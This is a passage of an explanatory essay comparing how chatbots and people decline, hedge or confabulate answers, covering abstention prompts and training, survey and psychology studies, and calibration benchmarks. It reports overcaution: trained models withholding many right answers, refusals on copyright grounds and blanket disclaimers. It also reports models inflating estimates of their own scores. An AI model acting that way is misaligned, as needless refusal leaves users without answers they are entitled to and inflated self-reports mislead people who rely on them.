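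Tests with extreme payoffs give further reason to doubt that models calculate whether an answer is worth giving. Zong and colleagues raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 point to 100, in a version of the prompt without the principles. A model should then answer only if it is more than 99% sure, but GPT-5 mini withheld 47% of its wrong answers, compared with 48% when the penalty was 1 point. When "I don't know" earned 40 points and a right answer still earned 1, the model should never have answered, but GPT-5 mini still gave about two-thirds of the right answers it had. Mentioning a reward for abstaining seems to make models more cautious without making them compare the payoffs.

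When the prompt didn't ask for a confidence number, GPT-5 mini answered only 25% of the questions instead of 56%, and was worse at choosing which ones to decline. A simpler method gave most of the benefit for this model. When the researchers ranked its answers by stated confidence and kept only the highest-ranked, up to the number the model had chosen to give, those answers were slightly more accurate than the model's own selection. With Gemini and Llama, the full prompt did better than the ranking.

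### Teaching a model to decline

Training could in principle teach a model to decline questions it would otherwise get wrong, however the prompt is worded. The usual method requires a large set of questions with known answers, from which the model learns to say "I don't know" where it used to be wrong. Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, tried using the model's own uncertainty instead of known answers.

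They had six open models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, answer a set of training questions, and recorded the average log-probability each model gave to the tokens of its answer. They trained each model to reply "I'm not sure" to the questions with the lowest averages and to repeat its original answer to the others, whether or not it was right. They then tested the models on 700 TriviaQA and PopQA questions about different subjects.

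The table shows four of the models before and after training, per 100 questions. It assumes that the untrained models answered every question.

| | Right answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 29 → 12 | 71 → 7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 → 32 | 44 → 6 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 24 → 6 | 76 → 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42 → 16 | 58 → 3 |

Training on doubt worked about as well as training on known answers, which is useful because writing thousands of checked answers is expensive. But both methods removed a large share of the right answers. The best model in the table, Llama 3.1 8B, lost 24 of its 56 right answers while avoiding 38 wrong ones. That is close to the loss that Yona and colleagues calculated for a model that declines whenever it is unsure.

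Asaria and colleagues report that the trained models avoided about seven errors for every correct answer they withheld. In the table, that ratio ranges from under 2 to about 4, so the figure of seven must come from a more lenient setting, in which the model declines only its most doubtful answers and gives more wrong ones. The ratio also makes weak models look better than they are. Qwen3 1.7B was wrong about three-quarters of the time, so even declining at random would have avoided about three errors for each correct answer withheld.

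The method could not catch many of the errors that remained under the lenient setting. On 36% of all questions, the model was wrong but too confident for its answer to be flagged. The training taught the model to repeat its confident answers, so it reinforced these errors along with the correct answers.

Reinforcement learning is a more direct approach, since a developer can penalize wrong answers. Terven and colleagues did this with Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters. Each prompt stated a confidence threshold *t*. The model earned 1 − *t* for a right answer, lost *t* for a wrong one, and received zero for declining. At a threshold of 85%, it therefore lost almost six times as much for a wrong answer as it earned for a right one.

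In an earlier phase of the same project, the researchers trained two versions of each of three models, one with this reward and one with the ordinary kind, which doesn't penalise wrong answers. They scored every version with penalties for errors. On TriviaQA, Qwen3-14B averaged 0.034 points per question after training with penalties and −0.133 after training without them. Training with penalties also raised the scores of the two smaller models on TriviaQA, and of all three models on a second set of questions, NQ-Open. This supports Kalai and colleagues' argument more directly than their own experiment does, because the researchers changed the training reward and observed how the models answered.

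The main study tried to improve on this by varying the model's training. It also tested leaving the answering model unchanged and training a separate copy, the selector, to judge whether each proposed answer to a question is right. The table gives answers per 100 questions, averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%.

| | TriviaQA: right / wrong | NQ-Open: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, threshold stated in the prompt | 45 / 34 | 15 / 42 |
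| Best of four kinds of reinforcement learning | 22 / 6 | 5 / 5 |
| Untrained model's own confidence, corrected and used as a filter | 16 / 5 | 4 / 7 |
| Trained selector | 26 / 4 | 5 / 4 |

On TriviaQA, reinforcement learning removed 28 of the 34 wrong answers, but also about half of the right ones. The selector removed slightly more of the wrong answers and slightly fewer of the right ones. An automatic exact-match check graded the answers, so some that it marked wrong were correct but worded differently. The selector still did better when a person reviewed a sample of the replies with help from ChatGPT.

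The differences between the four kinds of reinforcement learning were too unstable to rank them, possibly in part because of how the method assigns rewards. The training samples several replies to a question and rewards each according to how much better it did than the others. If every reply attempts an answer, a right one always earns exactly one point more than a wrong one, whether the threshold is 60% or 90%. The size of the penalty matters only when at least one reply declines, so a model that seldom declines gets little training in when to decline.

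After training and adjusting everything on TriviaQA, the researchers tested whether the habit carries over to NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google. Every method scored below zero on the new questions, so a user who applied the stated thresholds would have done better with a model that always declined. The selector was still fairly good at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but the confidence levels it had learned on TriviaQA did not suit these harder questions.

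Moon found that a trained habit of declining can be fragile even when the questions don't change. In one experiment, OLMo 3 learned from examples when to decline at thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a 30% threshold, where it should have answered more. Training on four thresholds instead of two mostly corrected this ordering. Neither version declined reliably when asked to be brief. At a 75% threshold, the first version answered 1% of the questions, but more than 90% when the prompt also asked it to reply in a few words.

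## Whether people do better

A solicitor who is asked at a party whether a neighbour may cut down a shared hedge will probably say "it depends" or "you'd need proper advice". The solicitor may not know this part of the law, but one who knows it well might say the same. A casual answer that turned out wrong could lead to a complaint, a careful one would take ten minutes of questions, and the neighbour could be a client, whose affairs are confidential. Fear of embarrassment stops many people from guessing, but it can also silence someone who has the right answer and isn't sure of it.

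An honest "I don't know" reflects what the speaker knows, while "it depends" may reflect only what a direct answer would cost.

### Non-answers from people who know

The psychologist Janet Bavelas and her colleagues studied such replies using social dilemmas. If a friend asks how you liked a present that you disliked, "I hated it" is unkind and "I loved it" is a lie. People tended to reply vaguely, although they knew what they thought of the present.

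Politicians face similar dilemmas in most interviews. Peter Bull and Kate Mayer analysed eight television interviews from the 1987 British election campaign and found that Margaret Thatcher and Neil Kinnock each failed to answer more than half of the questions. A party leader who won't say whether taxes will rise usually knows the party's plans. In experiments by Todd Rogers and Michael Norton, many listeners didn't notice when a speaker answered a different question on a similar subject, and listeners preferred a fluent answer to the wrong question over a halting answer to the right one.

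"I don't know" is more informative, at least in surveys, where respondents have less to lose. Robert Luskin and John Bullock discouraged that response in two national surveys about politics to test whether people who give it know the answer. Right answers to multiple-choice questions rose a lot, but mostly through lucky guesses. On open questions, where luck helps little, the rise was real but small. Most people who say they don't know a political fact apparently don't. The same seems true of GPT-5 mini, which was right about one time in five when Zong and colleagues made it guess after it had answered "I don't know".

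People differ in how sure they need to be before they answer. Jeffery Mondak and Mary Anderson estimated that about half of the gap between men's and women's scores on American political knowledge tests arose because women said "don't know" more often and men guessed. A test that counts only right answers gives an advantage to people who guess, as it does to chatbots that guess.

### Opinions on a law that doesn't exist

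People also answer questions when they can't know the answer. In a survey in the Cincinnati area, George Bishop and colleagues (1980) asked whether a law they had invented, the 1975 Public Affairs Act, should be repealed. About a third of respondents gave an opinion. When interviewers began by asking whether people had an opinion on the matter, fewer than a tenth gave one.

These answers differ somewhat from hallucinations, because the question implies that the Act exists and a polite respondent takes the interviewer's word for it. Someone who distrusts the government can then favour repeal on general grounds, without claiming to have read the law. This is more like a chatbot accepting a user's false assumption. The fall from a third to under a tenth is more useful here, because it shows that most of these people would decline to answer once the interviewer made it easy.

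Paulhus, Harms and colleagues (2003), in *The Over-Claiming Technique*, measured a more direct kind of false claim, in which people say they know things that don't exist. Their questionnaire asks people to rate how well they know each of 150 names, events, books, products and other items, from 0 ("never heard of it") to 6 ("know it very well"). The researchers made up 30 of the items to look plausible beside the real ones, and they count any rating above 0 for a made-up item as overclaiming.

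They score the answers with signal detection theory, which separates knowledge from readiness to say yes. Suppose Ann claims to know 90% of the real items and 40% of the invented ones, while Ben claims 60% and 10%. The usual measure of accuracy, *d*′, converts each percentage to a position on the normal curve and takes the difference:

*d*′ = *z*(share of real items claimed) − *z*(share of invented items claimed)

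For Ann this is 1.28 − (−0.25), or about 1.53, and for Ben it is 0.25 − (−1.28), also about 1.53. They are equally good at telling real items from invented ones, but Ann says yes much more readily. On a quiz that counted only the real items, Ann would score 108 and Ben 72. Those scores would leave out the invented items they said yes to, 12 for Ann and 3 for Ben.

In a small preliminary study of 44 students, accuracy correlated with IQ scores (0.48), while readiness to say yes correlated with how knowledgeable the students thought they were (0.40). Even when people were warned that some items were invented, the questionnaire still identified those who exaggerate their qualities in other ways.

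A person who rates an invented author 1 out of 6 is claiming much less than a chatbot that invents a biography, and may only feel that the name sounds familiar. The fault may still be similar, since Lindsey and colleagues found that a half-familiar name could be enough to stop a model from refusing to answer. To compare people with chatbots properly, researchers would have to ask people what the invented author wrote.

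### Invented reasons

People readily make up explanations for their own behavior. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe a study in which 52 passers-by at a stall judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, yet nobody gave its position as a reason. When the researchers asked whether position could have affected the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

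In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and later named the first detergent that came to mind. Across eight such cues, memorising the pair doubled the frequency of the expected answer (Tide, for the detergent cue) from 10% to 20%. When students explained their answers, they hardly ever mentioned the word pairs, saying instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that they liked the box. Some of these explanations may have been right, since about half of the students who gave the expected answer would presumably have given it anyway. But the students left out something that had clearly influenced them as a group.

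Nisbett and Wilson conclude that people often explain their behaviour with a general theory about what usually causes such behaviour, instead of observing their own thoughts. For example, readers of a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* thought a description of a baby's messy crib had made the passage more moving. Others who read the passage without the description found it equally moving, but predicted that the description would have added to the effect. Both groups apparently shared a theory about what moves readers that was wrong in this case.

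The researchers admit they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so the experiments don't show how often people misjudge their reasons in daily life. Critics also objected that the paper never defined the mental processes people supposedly can't report. They reanalysed a related experiment by Nisbett and found that people did have some insight into their own judgements.

People can admit that they don't know how their minds work. Nisbett and Wilson repeat an example from the psychologist George Miller, in which someone gives their mother's maiden name and, when asked how they came up with it, can say only that it just came to them. People have no everyday theory of how a name comes to mind, but everyone has ready reasons for preferring one pair of stockings. This suggests that people admit ignorance more easily when they have no plausible answer to give. A chatbot can produce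 plausible wording for almost any question.

### Confabulation in the clinic

Some people with a severe lack of vitamin B1, usually from years of heavy drinking, develop Korsakoff's syndrome, which destroys much of their recent memory. A patient who has spent weeks on a ward may tell a visitor about that morning's work at the office. The patient believes this and may even get up to leave for a meeting. The neurologist Armin Schnider has traced many such stories to real events from earlier in the patient's life.

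Confabulation looks like a chatbot's false answer to a listener, and in one respect it may also arise in the same way. Many people with severe amnesia say that they can't remember, so a gap in memory isn't enough to cause confabulation. Some process that normally checks memories before the person states them must also fail. Claude 3.5 Haiku likewise made things up when its default refusal failed.

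Patients who confabulate also differ from chatbots. They confabulate mainly about their own lives, while chatbots invent book titles and strangers' birthdays. A patient who gets up for a meeting is acting on a belief, but DeepSeek-V3 gave a different birthday for Adam Kalai each time, which suggests it had no stable belief about the date. The patient also has brain damage, while a chatbot that makes things up may be working as its training shaped it.

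Benzon (2023), in *A quick remark on so-called “hallucinations” in LLMs and humans*, argues that making things up is the natural use of language for people too, and that they tie their words to reality because they have to deal with others who can see the same things. The evidence is that the mind wanders when it has nothing to do, but a daydreamer isn't asserting anything. A commenter gives a better example, from patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of the brain. When researchers showed a nude picture only to the right half of one patient's brain, the patient giggled. The left half, which controls speech, hadn't received the picture, and the patient explained the giggling by saying that the doctor asked such funny questions.

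### People and chatbots on the same tasks

Few studies have put the same questions to people and chatbots and asked both how sure they were. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) did so in five experiments. In the first two, people and chatbots predicted American football results and Oscar winners. In the third, they guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. The last two were quizzes with two possible answers per question. One covered hard-to-find facts, such as whether more or fewer than 75 baseball players hit exactly one home run in 2024. The other covered an unnamed university, such as whether its most expensive jacket cost more than $125.

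In the last three experiments, everyone estimated their score before and after the main round, without learning which answers were right. The table gives the average number right, the estimate before and the estimate after.

| | Sketches (20) | Hard-to-find facts (22) | University (30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.4 / 13.1 / 12.9 | 11.5 / 11.2 / 9.7 | 15.5 / 18.0 / 16.7 |
| ChatGPT | 12.5 / 13.2 / 16.1 | 13.8 / 17.1 / 17.2 | 16.3 / 22.7 / 22.9 |
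| Gemini | 0.9 / 10.0 / 14.4 | 9.8 / 14.8 / 16.5 | 16.7 / 17.8 / 20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet | – | 16.2 / 14.1 / 15.1 | 19.3 / 18.9 / 20.3 |
| Claude Haiku | – | 13.2 / 14.8 / 13.7 | 14.1 / 18.0 / 17.5 |

Before each task, people were overconfident about the sketches and the questions about the university, but not about the hard-to-find facts. ChatGPT, Gemini and Haiku were overconfident every time, while Sonnet slightly underestimated how well it would do. Afterwards, ChatGPT and Gemini raised their estimates, though ChatGPT's rose only a little on the two quizzes. Gemini recognised about one of the 20 sketches, then estimated that it had recognised 14. The survey by Liu and colleagues cites similar findings that models grew more certain as debates and long tasks went on.

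Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's announcement of the study, reports that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards. It quotes Trent Cash's example of someone who expects to get 18 questions right, gets 15, and then estimates 16. The table shows that people lowered their estimates in all three experiments, but this made them more accurate only when they had started too high. On the hard-to-find facts, their first estimate was about right and their second was below the 11 expected from tossing a coin. Haiku also lowered its estimate both times, and each new estimate was more accurate.

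Averaging people's estimates also makes them look better calibrated than they were, because high and low guesses cancel out. Before the quiz on hard-to-find facts, the group's average estimate was within half a question of its average score, but the typical person was off by 3.5 questions. ChatGPT was off by 3.4. By this stricter measure, the chatbots were closer than people in 13 of 24 comparisons, equally close in four and further off in seven.

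Cash and colleagues also measured discrimination, using the area under the ROC curve. On the hard-to-find facts, people scored 0.50, no better than chance, while Sonnet scored 0.65. But people got only 11.5 of those 22 questions right, so they were mostly guessing and had very few known answers to tell apart from their guesses. The sketches are a better test of human self-knowledge, because people recognised most of them but not all. The average person scored 0.83 on the sketches and ChatGPT scored 0.77. The study tested free chatbots from 2023 to early 2025, so its figures don't show how people compare with current models.

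### Newer comparisons

*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares 15 models with a single human volunteer, who answered 200 multiple-choice questions with internet access and one minute for each. The volunteer got 70.5% right and had a Brier score of 0.105. Someone with the same accuracy who stated 70.5% confidence every time would have scored 0.208, so the volunteer could clearly tell good answers from bad. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for choosing at random and stating 25% confidence. The best models were about as good as this volunteer, but one person's results can't show whether they match people in general.

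A much larger comparison tested people and models on portraits rather than facts. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models with 1,667 adults who had judged images from the same set. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties and 65.9% for those in their sixties. Claude Fable 5 identified every AI portrait but also labelled 23% of the real photographs as AI-generated.

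The researchers conclude that models still lack people's balance between suspicion and trust, since people in every age group leaned neither way on average. Here too, averaging makes people look more balanced, because suspicious and trusting individuals cancel out, while each model counts as a single observer. The confidence results are also hard to compare, because people rated their confidence after the session and models rated theirs for each image. More confident people tended to have done better. The models' ratings were mostly poor indicators of which answers were right, though the newest models had improved.

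Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people's confidence changes too little with difficulty, so they are overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in language models, though it tested no people. The researchers asked 11 models to guess a person's age at death from their sex and the age they had already reached. On average, the models gave their guesses a 34% chance of falling within one year of the truth, but the real chance was about 10%. They gave an 81% chance of falling within 20 years, but the real chance was 92%.

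This makes average overconfidence a poor way to compare people with chatbots. If a quiz is easy for a chatbot and hard for people, people may look more overconfident only because they know less. Researchers need questions at many levels of difficulty to compare a person and a model where both are right about equally often. *GRACE* (2025) comes closer to this than most tests. It gives people and models the same series of clues to a trivia answer, and checks how early each gets it right and how confident the wrong guesses are. Models did well when the clues were unambiguous, but were inaccurate and overconfident when the clues were abstract.

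### Chatbots' own stock replies

Chatbots also give canned non-answers. One *ConfidenceBench* question asks for the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. Models from OpenAI and Google's Gemini 2.5 family often refused such questions, usually because they wouldn't reproduce copyrighted text. Like the solicitor's "it depends", such a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly. ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random guess with 25% confidence, which treats it as ignorance.

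Even a model's "unknown" may be a stock reply. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) presents a way to check. When a model picks "unknown" from a list of options, the researchers remove that option, tell the model it can work out the answer, and ask again. Luskin and Bullock did something similar with survey respondents, and here too some of the new right answers will be lucky guesses.

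The most common stock reply is the notice under the chat window. Michael and colleagues quote ChatGPT's: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The notice doesn't show which answers to check, and neither does a hedge on every answer or "consult a doctor" at the end of every reply about health.

### What a fair test needs

A fair comparison would require people and chatbots to answer the same questions with the same web access, time limit (if any) and stakes. Cash and colleagues paid people a cent for each right answer, with no penalty for wrong ones, while the chatbots had nothing to gain or lose. An open rubric could at least give both the same scoring rule, though a point may matter more to a person than to a program.

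A fair comparison would need to let both people and chatbots decline to answer. In the quizzes by Cash and colleagues, in *ConfidenceBench*, and in the portrait study, everyone had to choose an answer, so these studies couldn't measure the difference that started the argument, which is how readily people and chatbots decline. A good test would also let them hedge. Michael and colleagues left out 54 replies in which a model said "maybe" or "I'm not sure", because they had no rule for scoring them.

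The result would still depend on which people took part. Cash and colleagues point out that they compared average people with the best chatbots, since companies don't release the bad ones. On AA-Omniscience, an average person would probably leave nearly every question blank if allowed to. That would have scored higher than most 2025 models, but it wouldn't have helped anyone who needed an answer. A panel of experts, each answering only in their own field, would be much harder for models to match.

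The fairest comparison is with whoever the user would otherwise have asked, such as a pharmacist for a question about a drug or perhaps a friend for one about an old film. Expertise doesn't guarantee good calibration, though. Since at least the 1970s, the chances of rain given by American weather forecasters have closely matched how often it rained, but doctors in a 1981 study greatly overestimated the chance that patients with a cough had pneumonia. One likely reason for the difference is that forecasters find out the next day whether they were right.
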